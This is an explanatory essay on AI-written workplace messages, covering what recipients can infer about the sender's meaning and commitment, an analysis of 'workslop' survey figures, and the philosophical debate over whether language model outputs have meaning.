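# AI-written messages and the sender's commitment: whether recipients can tell what was meant, what was done and who answers for it

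## What is the complaint about pasted AI text?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write many of the emails, chat replies, status reports and comments on code that people send each other at work. Researchers use the term AI-mediated communication for communication between people in which an AI system changes, extends or writes the messages. Some senders edit the result closely, and others paste it in unread. As well as criticizing the prose, recipients have begun to complain that they cannot tell what the sender means, what work anyone did, or whether anybody will answer for claims that turn out to be false.

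A manager whose team is moving a company's records to a new system might get this message from an engineer: "We tested the backup on Tuesday and it restored cleanly. We will switch over on Friday." The first sentence reports work done, but "cleanly" is also a judgement, since somebody had to look at the restored data and decide that it was clean. The second sentence is a promise.

Normally the manager relies on a lot that is not in the message. She assumes that a test took place, that the engineer either ran it or heard from the person who did, and that "Tuesday" came from his memory or a log. She has worked with him for two years and knows that he would not write "cleanly" if the restore had thrown warnings. If she wonders which backup he means, she can ask, and he will know. So she tells the finance department that its system will be down on Friday afternoon. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra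 (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, a study of AI use at work, argue that coordination between colleagues depends on such inferences. People judge from a colleague's choice of words how attentive he or she is being, and they make assumptions about whether an email reflects the sender's own judgement and how far the sender will account for it.

Now suppose that the engineer typed "tell my manager the backup is fine and we're switching soon" into a chatbot, copied the reply and sent it without reading it. The test may have happened on Monday, or on Tuesday with forty warnings, which the engineer considers fine but would never have called clean. He may have meant only that the backup job ran, not that he had restored the data. Perhaps nobody has set a date for the switch, and he will learn that the message said Friday only when the manager replies. Or every word may be true. The manager can't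 tell which of these happened, because the text is the same in every case.

A language model can put "Tuesday" in the message even if the engineer never mentioned a day. The model takes the text so far, starting with the user's request (the prompt), and computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training on an enormous body of writing, and then from further training that rewards replies people find helpful. Updates about backups tend to give a day, a result and a next step, so the model is likely to include all three even when the prompt supplied none of them. The calculation itself doesn't check "Tuesday" against what happened that day. A model with access to the team's logs can look the date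 up, and an AI agent may even have run the test itself, but the recipient can't tell from the sentence alone whether the date came from a log or from the pattern of similar updates.

### Three questions inside one complaint

The irritated manager is conflating three questions: what the sentences mean, what the engineer meant by them, and what the engineer is answerable for. Philosophers of language have treated these questions separately for decades, mostly with human speakers in mind, and the answers can differ for the same message.

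The sentence meaning of a message is what its words mean by the conventions of the language, whoever or whatever produced them. Some philosophers dispute that a model's output has even this much meaning, but the manager has no trouble understanding the message. By the conventions of English, it means that a test took place on Tuesday, and it is false if none did.

What the engineer meant is called speaker meaning, which is what a person intends to get across by using certain words on a particular occasion. Paul Grice's 1957 article "Meaning" gave the standard analysis, in which a speaker means something by an utterance when the speaker intends the hearer to form a belief through recognising that very intention. If the engineer leaves a scorched disk on the manager's desk, she may conclude that the backup is lost, but she would conclude the same if the disk had got there by accident. When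 he tells her that the backup is lost, she believes it because she sees that he wants her to. Speaker meaning can also go well beyond the literal meaning of the words. To a manager who has worried about the move for a month, "it restored cleanly" may mean "you can stop worrying".

Because the engineer pasted the text without reading it, speaker meaning covers only part of it. He meant roughly "fine" and "soon", but he cannot have intended the manager to believe anything about Tuesday, because he did not know the word was there.

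People also do things by speaking, such as asserting, promising, apologising and ordering. J. L. Austin's lectures, published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), are about these acts, which are usually called speech acts. "We will switch over on Friday" could be a promise to the manager, a prediction or an instruction to the team. Austin was especially interested in how speech acts go wrong. Some misfire, so that the act never takes place. For example, a passer-by who smashes a bottle against a ship and calls out a name has not named the ship. Other acts do take place but are insincere. A man who promises to pay on Friday with no intention of paying has still promised, and his creditor can still complain on Saturday. It is not obvious which description fits the engineer's message about Friday, and people who object to pasted text draw on both.

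The remaining question is the engineer's commitment, meaning what he becomes answerable for by saying something, such as giving reasons, correcting errors and keeping promises. Robert Brandom built a theory of assertion on commitment in *Making It Explicit* (1994). In his theory, someone who asserts something takes on a responsibility to justify it if challenged, and also licenses other people to repeat it and refer any challenge back to the original speaker. When finance asks the manager how she knows that the backup works, she answers that the engineer tested it. Her answer is only as good as his ability to answer further questions about it. Brandom also treats commitment as public, because listeners keep score of what each speaker has taken on, and a speaker can be committed to things he never noticed he had said. So the engineer may be committed to Friday even if he never meant to be.

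The sociologist Erving Goffman's *Forms of Talk* (1981) splits the everyday notion of a speaker into three roles, which helps describe cases where the person who delivers the words did not write them. The animator is the "sounding box" that delivers the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, someone "committed to what the words say". In most talk one person fills all three roles, so the single word "speaker" is usually enough. Goffman's exceptions include a person who reads a deposition aloud and an interpreter who translates a speech as it is given. If the speech is a politician's, a speechwriter often composed the words to which the politician is committed.

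Van Nuenen and colleagues illustrate the roles with a press secretary, who delivers words that speechwriters composed on behalf of an office. Everyone in the briefing room can tell from the podium and its seal that the secretary is speaking for the office and not giving a private opinion. They argue that generative AI brings the same split between delivering and composing into ordinary exchanges, where there is no comparable sign of it and readers assume that whoever sent the words also wrote them.

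In the backup message, the engineer is the animator and the model did most of the author's work, but it is unclear who the principal is. Goffman observed that principals often speak as a "we", on behalf of a group, and the message uses "we" twice. An unread paste may therefore have made a whole team answerable for a test and a date. People often commit themselves to words they did not compose, as the politician at the lectern does, so the model's part in the wording cannot by itself be the problem.

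### Where the complaint came from

Programmers wrote much of the early protest against pasted AI text, and they treated the problem as one of etiquette. In *It's rude to show AI output to people*, the software engineer Alex Martsinovich gave them the phrase "proof-of-thought" for what had gone missing. The essay was in circulation by 3 October 2025, when a blog post on AI manners, Oblomovka's *god shut up about AI, part 32* (2025), cited it with approval. It opens with the aliens of Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, which are intelligent but not conscious. They take human chatter for an act of war because decoding it takes effort and yields nothing useful. Martsinovich reports feeling the same way when reading other people's AI text.

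The argument is that writing used to take longer than reading, so a text was evidence that a person had spent time on it. Models now produce text with almost no human effort, so that evidence is gone. A person who forwards raw output vouches for it with their reputation, and so gives a false sign that someone thought about it. Martsinovich's rule is that people may relay AI output only if they have adopted it, meaning that they take it as their own word, or if the recipient has agreed to receive it. Sending "I asked ChatGPT and this is what it said" uninvited breaks the rule, but offering to share the log of a useful chat does not. If a colleague has generated code in fifteen minutes and wants a review, Martsinovich would ask why the colleague does not review it first. The essay leaves open what a sender must do to adopt a text.

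The web page *Stop Sloppypasta* gives people with this complaint something to send to an offending colleague. It defines sloppypasta as chatbot output pasted word for word at someone, "unread, unrefined, and unrequested". *Entries for March 16, 2026* (2026), a developer's blog digest, recorded the page trending that day on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The page describes three kinds of offender. The Eager Beaver drops a generic essay on the German market into a live discussion about whether the company should expand there. The OrAIcle answers a colleague's specific question about falling email open rates with a list of everything that can make open rates fall. The Ghostwriter presents a chatbot's survey of competitors as personal research, with no dates or sources. The first two admit where the text came from, and their colleagues mainly lose time. The Ghostwriter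 hides the source, so colleagues have no reason to check the work. The two-sentence backup message, pasted unread and sent under the engineer's name, is an example of the Ghostwriter.

Etiquette writers usually combine two separate complaints about pasted AI text: it wastes the recipient's time, and no one answers for what it says. The programming blog tombedor.dev describes a case where the first complaint remains even though the sender was open about the second. The blogger had proposed a design, and a teammate sent back an AI-written critique, warning that he had not read it and that it might not be entirely accurate. The warning left little doubt that the teammate did not stand behind the critique, but the blogger was still annoyed and wondered why a document that was not worth the teammate's time should be worth anyone else's. A frank disclaimer can make clear who answers for a text,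 but it does not reduce the time needed to read it. Surveys of "workslop", AI-generated work content that looks finished but does not advance the task, have tried to quantify this burden.

Deb Roy, a professor of media arts and sciences at MIT, shifted the discussion from manners to consequences in *Words Without Consequence*, an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 15 February 2026. Roy (2026) argues that people ordinarily take care over what they say because false or reckless words can bring disapproval, legal penalties or a damaged reputation. These consequences require a continuing agent whose future can get worse. MIT News quotes the essay as saying that with language models "there is no such locus". If the manager reprimands the chatbot about Tuesday, for example, the chatbot has no standing in the company to lose.

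The engineer does have standing to lose, and Roy's next essay, "Who stands behind the words?" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, takes up the human side. Dizikes (2026), in an interview about the essay in *Q&A*, reports Roy's view that somebody should be answerable for every piece of text in public life, whatever its origin. One of the cases is public consultation on government policy, where officials had learned to spot mass-produced fake comments, but AI now makes realistic ones that are much harder to dismiss. Across the two essays, Roy argues that a model cannot bear the consequences of its words, so a person must. This does not imply that a message is empty because a model drafted it.

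### The strong version and the weak version

Some critics hold that pasted AI text communicates nothing at all. The fullest statement of this strong version of the complaint is *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by a writer who posts as TsviBT and who describes a sentence from a language model as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". TsviBT argues that people want access to the thinking behind the words, so that they can ask for examples, probe a vague term, watch the speaker change their mind, and keep track of how often the speaker turns out to be right. On this view, to assert something is to stake some reputation on it and to stay available for questions. TsviBT claims that model text has no such thinking behind it and so cannot give people what they want from communication, however good it looks.

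TsviBT anticipates the objection that a text's origin shouldn't matter if a person and a model would produce exactly the same words, and replies that readers do more than take in words. The manager's next step depends on how the sentence came about. If the engineer watched the restore finish, she can ask him what he saw, but if the sentence came from a prompt that said "fine", there is nothing further to ask about. This seems right, and it explains why a true pasted message can still leave her worse off than a true message the engineer wrote himself.

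The essay also claims, more narrowly, that the text is not the *sender's* testimony even if models turn out to have minds. It concedes that the more a sender reworks the text, the less the objection applies. Both points fit the backup case better than the slogan about no one speaking to no one, because an engineer who read the draft, changed "Tuesday" to "Monday" and pressed send has told his manager something.

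The same essay raises another difficulty for the strong version, the claim that nobody spoke. TsviBT insists that people who post model text cannot excuse their errors afterwards by saying that it was only AI output, and compares the excuse to false bookkeeping. But if the post had said nothing, there would be no entry to falsify. The charge makes sense only if sending the text made the sender answerable for something, which is closer to Brandom's view than to the strong version.

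The weak version of the complaint accepts that pasted text communicates something, but objects that recipients can no longer answer questions about the sender's role. *Stop Sloppypasta* lists several: whether the sender checked the output, who is to blame for a mistake, the person or the tool, and whether the sender looked and missed the mistake or never looked. On this version, the manager has received a report, a judgement and a promise, but she doesn't know which of them the engineer would defend if she rang him.

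The weak version of the complaint is more defensible, and one can make it without being hostile to AI drafting. The software engineer Sean Goedecke thinks it is acceptable to show people AI output as long as it is not slop, and he is relaxed about having a model write messages to one's boss, though not to one's spouse. The weak version is compatible with his view, provided the boss can tell what the sender has checked. *Stop Sloppypasta* overreaches when it concludes that readers must now treat all correspondence as untrusted by default. The manager can still consider the engineer's record, check the server logs or make a phone call. She may now need to do so for a message that used to be enough by itself, and how much that matters will vary with the colleague and the stakes.

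Recipients of AI-written messages may want only a few plain facts instead. Armin Ronacher, an open-source developer, complained in May 2026 about AI-written problem reports filed against Pi, a coding tool. Willison (2026) quotes him describing reports full of confident guesses about causes, with suggested fixes that often pointed to the wrong code. Ronacher asks instead for the command the person ran, what they expected, what actually happened, and the exact error or log. A person could observe each of these and can be asked about them afterwards. The engineer's equivalent would be a line saying which backup he restored, to which machine, and what he saw when it finished.

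## How often does AI text confuse people at work?

Essays and blog posts show that pasted AI text annoys some people, but not how many. The best-known attempt to count them comes from BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a workplace coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues published it in September 2025 in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, the Harvard Business Review article that coined the term.

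The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. They described workslop to respondents without using the word, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*. The economist Jason Collins (2025) copied out the main question in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* while the questionnaire was still online. The question was whether respondents had received work content that they believed was AI-generated, and that looked as though it completed a task but was actually unhelpful, low quality, or "seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". A note added that the content could be a document, slide deck, email or piece of code, and might have been too long, hard to read, fancy or different in tone from normal. Respondents then estimated how much of the work they had received from colleagues in the past month fitted this description.

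About 40% said they had received workslop in that month. On average, these recipients estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, an infographic for employers, gives this figure as a share of "all work received", which is too high. If the other 60% of respondents received none, and everyone receives roughly the same amount of work, the share across the whole sample is about 6%. Around 40% of workslop passed between peers, 18% went from employees to their managers, and 16% came from managers or people above them.

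Recipients also thought less of the senders. About half saw the colleague as less creative, capable and reliable than before, 42% as less trustworthy and 37% as less intelligent. Roughly a third were less willing to work with that person again. Collins notes that about 10% of respondents said receiving workslop made a colleague seem *more* creative, capable and so on, so some of these answers may be careless.

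Sincere answers could still be unfair to the sender. In *AI Workslop*, the philosopher Karl de Fine Licht (2026) points out that the definition covers only the quality of the output and the tool that produced it. An overloaded employee who tried hard can send the same hollow report as a colleague who didn't try at all. De Fine Licht concludes that a recipient's anger doesn't reliably show what the sender did, although low effort may often be the cause of the poor work.

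### How the researchers reached $9 million

Respondents said that each incident took them an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. The researchers combined the time estimates with respondents' self-reported salaries and arrived at a cost of $186 a month. BetterUp's infographic explains that this is the cost per *affected* employee, meaning one who receives workslop. Many summaries drop the qualification, including another of the company's own pages, BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*. To get an annual figure for a company of 10,000 people, the researchers multiplied by the share of employees affected and by twelve months:

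$186 × 0.41 × 10,000 × 12 ≈ $9.15 million

That is about $76 per month when averaged over all 10,000 employees. The calculation uses 41%, but the article's headline result is 40%. At 40%, the total would be $8.93 million, slightly less than the "over $9 million" in the article.

The monthly cost also implies more than one incident a month. If a typical recipient dealt with only one, $186 for 1 hour and 56 minutes would mean pay of about $96 an hour, or $200,000 a year for full-time work, and few desk workers earn that much.

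### Why later reports give 41%, or 38% and 3.4 hours

The 41% comes from the same 1,150 people. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, describe it as the share who could recall a specific instance of workslop that affected their work. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) repeated it in June as the share who had received workslop in the preceding month. That report and the original article both describe the survey of late summer 2025, so the one-point difference between them does not show that the problem grew in the nine months separating them.

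The 38% comes from the research team's later preprint, *Workslop*, which Alex Liebscher and five colleagues released in 2026. *Workslop* surveyed a representative sample of 962 full-time US desk workers and estimates that recipients lose around 3.4 hours a month. The earlier figure of 1 hour and 56 minutes was for a single incident, so together the two figures imply a little under two incidents a month for each recipient. At 3.4 hours, a monthly cost of $186 would correspond to pay of about $55 an hour, which is more believable than $96.

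De Fine Licht quotes the preprint's figures as 37.6% and 3.3 hours, probably from a different version. He also reports that recipients had received workslop from an average of 2.2 colleagues, about one in five of the people they regularly worked with, a result missing from the magazine articles. The burden may therefore come from a minority of people in each workplace.

The preprint's abstract doesn't explain how the 962 respondents relate to the original 1,150. They may be the same people after the researchers excluded some answers, or a new sample. Either way, the same team asked about the same experience, so getting similar figures (38% and 40%) is weak evidence that other researchers would find the same.

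### What the cost figure leaves out

Collins mainly objects that the researchers did not compare AI work with the poor work people would have sent without it. Colleagues wrote muddled memos long before chatbots existed, and Collins says he has spent more than two hours a month fixing such work himself. A person who sends careless AI text might otherwise have written something just as careless, possibly worse. To find how much time recipients lose because of AI, the researchers would have to subtract the time they would have spent dealing with that person's own writing.

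Liebscher, one of the researchers, told the journalist Katie Jacobs in *Stop the workslop* that each instance took about 20 minutes more than it would have if the sender had not used AI. If so, AI accounts for only about a sixth of the two hours, and the $9 million falls to roughly $1.6 million. Even that figure depends on recipients imagining what the sender would have written without AI. It is also based on a fixed number of documents, though some might never have existed if a person had had to write them.

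Collins also objects that the survey counted only bad AI work. Respondents weren't asked how often colleagues had sent them helpful AI-written work, or how much time they had saved by using AI themselves. A company could lose two hours of a manager's time to one confusing report and gain ten hours from better drafts elsewhere. In its infographic, BetterUp calls the $9 million "a floor, not a ceiling" because the figure omits damaged relationships and staff turnover. But the figure also omits savings, so the net cost could be lower than $9 million or even negative.

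The question's wording is a further weakness because it requires respondents to guess where the text came from and how hard the sender worked. De Fine Licht argues that both are difficult to judge, since a model can supply fluent prose, the right terminology and a familiar format with almost no effort from the sender. Respondents will have blamed AI for some bad writing by people and mistaken some AI writing for a colleague's own. Secrecy makes the guess harder. Almost a third of the 25,000 UK workers surveyed by the consulting firm Deloitte between 7 May and 10 June 2026 used generative AI at work without their employer's knowledge, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*.

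Senders know whether they used AI and have little reason to confess falsely to sending poor work, so their admissions are better evidence than recipients' guesses that the practice is common. In the January 2026 article, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock report that 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality. One in ten said this was true of half or more of it. Axios had earlier reported a figure of 18% of those who used AI at work from the same survey, perhaps because it did not count people who sent such work only rarely. In *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report University of Melbourne research that supports these admissions indirectly. The research found that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it,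 although relying on a text is not the same as sending it to someone.

BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result. Its infographic ends by presenting the company's coaching platform as the way to get the review habits and confident AI users that prevent workslop, and its chief executive, Alexi Robichaux, is a co-author of the January article. The answers could still be accurate, and the team has posted data and code for the preprint, but the commercial interest is a reason to put more weight on what respondents reported experiencing than on the dollar figure BetterUp calculated from their answers. Many US desk workers say they receive poor work that they attribute to AI, and about half say they have sent some, but the net cost of AI-written work to employers remains unknown.

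### Wrong, too long, or unclear about what the sender meant

The word workslop covers several harms, one of which is wrong content. Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock describe a researcher whose manager had ChatGPT write up the researcher's findings, with tables and a discussion. What came back was wrong, and the researcher felt "gaslit". In the original article, a retail director checked a piece of workslop against their own research, set up meetings with other supervisors, and then redid the work. The director may have understood every sentence but still had to work to find out whether the sentences were true.

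AI text can also be accurate but so long that the recipient has trouble finding the one thing they need. Axios mentions health care providers who complained that patients were sending them long AI-generated reports, which diagnosed the patients' problems from fitness-tracker data with no real medical basis. Those reports were probably wrong, but even an accurate one would take a doctor time to read. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a Microsoft study of work etiquette, 18.9% of respondents said that senders who skip review or editing pass that work on to their readers.

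The harm that matters most here is that recipients can't tell what the sender meant. In the clearest case in the original article, a frontline manager at a technology company received an email and could not work out "what he actually meant to say". The manager estimated that it took an hour or two to get everybody together and repeat the information clearly. *How ‘workslop’ is wasting workers’ time and creating AI resentment* (MacLellan, 2025) also mentions employees who held a meeting to discuss a mystifying memo.

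The manager's account gives no sign that the information in the email was false, and somebody in the room could explain it briefly once people asked. The team needed someone who could say which point was important and what each of them should do next. Checking the facts or summarizing the email would not have met that need. The case shows that AI text can be confusing, but not that it is more confusing than ordinary bad writing, since people also hold meetings to clear up emails that colleagues wrote without AI.

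An employee of a technology company noticed that their performance review didn't sound like their manager and reused phrases from the employee's self-evaluation. According to Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, the employee felt unappreciated and "gave up all hope" of promotion. The wording was probably clear, but the employee couldn't tell whether the manager had formed the opinions in the review, and a review is of little use to someone who doubts that.

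The surveys mostly do not separate these harms. The closest figure comes from the BetterUp and Stanford survey, in which 38% of respondents said that workslop left them confused, 53% annoyed and 22% offended. If only recipients answered that question, about 15% of the whole sample had received confusing AI work within a month. But a respondent could tick "confused" because the numbers in a report did not add up, or because they could not see why anyone had sent it. The researchers' estimate of nearly two hours per incident also combines time spent correcting errors, cutting length and asking what someone meant.

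The survey also misses misunderstandings that nobody notices. The manager who takes the engineer's backup message at face value isn't confused, so she wouldn't report it as workslop even if the engineer meant something else. The better written the message was, the less likely she would be to ask. To count such cases, researchers would have to ask recipients what they took a message to mean and then ask the senders what they meant.

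### Other surveys, and whether better models help

Several organisations ran their own surveys in 2026. The results confirm that people complain about AI work, but the questions differ so much that the percentages are hard to compare. Zety, a company that helps people write résumés, polled 1,000 US workers, and 55% said they had received workslop from a manager or supervisor, according to HCAMag's *AI 'workslop' puts leadership trust at risk, report finds*. In the BetterUp and Stanford survey, 40% had received any in the past month, and 16% of that came from people senior to them. A change in managers' behaviour is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Zety's definition is broader, since it includes polished AI work that lacks "proper review", and its respondents may have been thinking of more than the past month. In both surveys, people thought less of colleagues who sent them workslop. HR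 Dive reports that 74% of Zety's respondents said it lowered their trust in the quality of the sender's work.

Deloitte's survey of 25,000 UK workers is much larger, but it is mainly about people's own use of AI. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 63% had used AI tools at work and that half of those users had received no formal guidance or training. These figures do not show how often AI text confuses people, though widespread use without guidance may well lead to confusing messages. In separate research published in 2026, Deloitte found that 81% of UK leaders, managers and workers were concerned that colleagues were using AI to appear more productive. That figure measures suspicion, which people can have without ever having received a bad document from a colleague.

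Other surveys come closer to counting benefits as well as costs, as Collins demands, though most of their sponsors sell AI products to employers. The software company Workday reported in January 2026 that rework, such as correcting errors and checking output, used up almost 40% of the time AI saved, according to BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output*. Glean, which also sells workplace AI, surveyed 6,000 digital workers in the US, UK and Australia. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI saves workers 11 hours, but botsitting eats gains*, reports that they believed AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but that checking, fixing errors and switching between tools used up much of that time. IT Brief UK reported a less favourable survey in 2026, in which 42% of respondents spent more time checking AI material than they saved by using it, and 49% thought poor AI work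 was slowing their projects.

These results mostly describe people correcting their own AI tools' output, which differs from decoding a colleague's message. The automation company Zapier blurred the two by calling such output "workslop" in its survey of more than 1,100 US business users of AI. Tech Newsday's *workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week fixing "AI workslop"* (2026) reports that 58% of them spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output. Much of that time might benefit recipients. If an engineer spends ten minutes correcting a draft before sending it, those minutes count toward Zapier's total, but his manager may not have to call him to clarify the message.

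There is little direct evidence on whether the problem is growing or shrinking as models improve, because none of these surveys has yet asked similar groups of people the same question at intervals. The fall from 40% to 38% in the BetterUp and Stanford figures is too small to show a trend, and may only reflect which answers the researchers kept. Deloitte plans to repeat its UK survey every six months, which should show changes in how many people use AI and how many receive training. It won't show whether the messages people receive are any clearer unless Deloitte also asks about them.

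Better models should reduce the three harms at different rates. More accurate models will make fewer factual mistakes, and users can already ask for shorter drafts. Confusion about what the sender meant will probably decline most slowly, because even a better model has to guess what a vague prompt leaves out unless it can get the answer from the sender or look it up. If those guesses are written in smoother prose, recipients may report less workslop but misunderstand their colleagues just as often.

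## Do a language model's words mean anything?

Some philosophers deny that text from a language model means anything. If they are right, a recipient cannot misread it, and "We tested the backup on Tuesday" is neither true nor false when a chatbot produces it, only a string of letters that looks like a report. Their opponents find this hard to believe, but they disagree about what gives the words their meaning, and some of their accounts explain the meaning of "Tuesday" better than that of "the backup".

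The dispute concerns sentence meaning only. A sentence could mean something even if the model that produced it cannot assert or promise anything.

### The octopus on the cable

The recent debate owes much to a thought experiment in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place.

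The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it answers "Cool idea, great job!", because her friend used to reply that way to similar messages. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never learned what object the word "stick" refers to.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke. They gave GPT-2, a language model of the time, a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice on such questions, so the example was a poor forecast of what text-trained systems would fail to do.

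Some evidence also counts against the claim that nobody could recover people's intents from text alone. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of six models. The classifier could detect whether a user who shared something wanted recognition or an evaluation, even in versions of the models that had not yet had chatbot training. Three of the six models still tended to respond to the surface of the message. But representing a user's intent is different from having an intent of one's own, and the later debate is about whether a model needs its own intent for its words to mean anything.

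The octopus argument is about what the octopus can learn, so it doesn't settle whether the octopus's messages mean anything. The islander makes sense of the replies by giving the words their conventional English meanings, which they have whether or not the octopus has learned them. The manager can read "Tuesday" in the same way.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for the stronger conclusion that the words themselves are empty. Their argument has two premises:

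1. What an expression means on a particular occasion depends on the intentions of whoever produces it.
2. Language models do not have the intentions this requires.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no meaning.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their support for the claim about intentions with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would judge that Sita has said something false, even though her words also have a true reading, which her listeners would find more natural. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant.

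Pronouns and names raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. The name "Muhammad" could refer to any of millions of people. If Malik is five and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. "Ready" also depends on what the speaker has in mind, since a server can be ready for testing but not for customers.

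The backup message contains several such words. "We" could be the engineer's team or the whole department, "the backup" could be any of several, and the meaning of "cleanly" depends on how many warnings the speaker would accept.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye add a more general argument, because ambiguous words alone would not show that *every* output is meaningless. Marks on a screen have no meaning in themselves, and people could interpret any set of marks in infinitely many ways. Conventions narrow the choice, but they differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply, but they accept that intention has limits. For example, Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason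 to expect them to understand her.

These examples show that a speaker's intention, when there is one, can settle what the words mean. The claim that nothing else can settle it when there is no intention needs further argument. The boot example suggests that the place and the audience might, since they already do much to determine the meaning there.

### Do models lack the intentions?

On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, what a speaker means by a word depends on which concept led her to say it, even if she didn't consciously plan the word. Suppose Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment. When she says "bat", she means whichever one led her to speak. They argue that a language model has nothing comparable. The software first cuts text into tokens, which often don't match meaningful units, and it gives the letters b-a-t the same numerical code whether the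 text is about caves or cricket. The same kind of network can also process protein sequences or brain scans, so they doubt that anything inside it marks its input as language. When Sita gives someone directions to New York University, she remembers which train goes there. A model, they say, stores only information about which tokens tend to follow which.

The point about the shared code holds only for the first step of the calculation. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain that a model starts with a generic list of numbers for each token and then revises it, layer by layer, according to the surrounding words. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets the model connect "it" with "class". The numbers for "bat" will likewise differ between a sentence about a cave and one about a cricket pitch.

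Millière and Buckner also describe a "redescription fallacy", which is to infer from a model's being trained to predict tokens that it only predicts tokens. The training goal shaped the system but doesn't fully describe what the system does. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, object to the same inference. They point out that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but nobody concludes that it is *just* dyed linen and cotton. They also argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs and desires, so they would reject the premise that models lack the necessary intentions.

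Few others in this debate go so far, and having a detailed representation of bats is not the same as intending to tell anyone about them. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think that chatbots probably have no communicative intentions. Training scores a text by how much human raters would probably prefer it, and nothing guarantees that this rewards getting a particular reader to believe a particular thing. They also complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would consist of. Hattiangadi and Schoubye may therefore be right that models lack these intentions, even though one of their reasons depends on an incomplete description of how models work. Their claim that meaning requires intentions is easier to challenge.

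### Convention without intention

Stone and Stojnić reject that claim based on how people talk. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family felidae might slip and say "Rats belong to the family felidae." The speaker did not intend to use the word "rats," yet the sentence is false rather than meaningless, and it would be a wrong answer in a quiz. In another example, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed the doctor's instructions. Stone and Stojnić say it would be bizarre to tell her that she had imagined the meaning of the words.

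They attribute such slips to the way the brain selects words from a kind of mental dictionary, in which related entries compete. This is why people sometimes say "tennis bat" for "tennis racket". Which word a person has used depends on which entry won and where that entry came from, regardless of what the person wanted to say. A language model also selects from a stock of words that it acquired from people's use of them. Marks left in the sand by a wave in the shape of "Spain" are not a word, because they were not selected from any such stock.

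Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept some of this. The doctor did intend something by "test", and the person who said "rats" at least intended to speak English. These cases show that words can mean something other than what the speaker intended, but not that words can have meaning when whatever produced them has no intentions at all. Stone and Stojnić need their comparison with a chess program to show that. The program doesn't follow the rules of chess intentionally, but its designers built it to conform to them, and that is enough for its opponent to treat its output as real moves. People who deny that chatbot sentences have meaning would have to explain why language differs from chess in this respect.

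Words like "it" and "she" are the harder test, because the conventions of English don't assign them a fixed reference. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of discourse do more to settle what these words refer to than philosophers have assumed. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence is listing what each person did to him. The linguist Andrew Kehler found that people balk at "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The speaker obviously means Thatcher, but the parallel between the two clauses leads people to connect "her" with Reagan. If the speaker's intention determined what "her" refers to, people should have no trouble with the sentence.

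The Thatcher sentence is good evidence that grammar constrains pronouns regardless of what a speaker wants. The sentence about Phil supports Stone and Stojnić less well. Once a reader knows how its two clauses are connected, the rules determine who the pronoun refers to, but something still has to settle the connection. If a person said the sentence, we would naturally say that the speaker's thought settled it. If a chatbot produced it, there might be nothing that did.

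In the backup message, the rules determine what "it" refers to in "it restored cleanly", because "it" can only be the backup. They determine which backup "the backup" refers to only if the earlier conversation made one the obvious candidate.

Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar". Saying that a chatbot's sentence means something does not imply that the sentence is true or useful, that the chatbot has a mind, or even that the chatbot means anything by the sentence. They deliberately set aside the question of whether it does.

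### Words with a history

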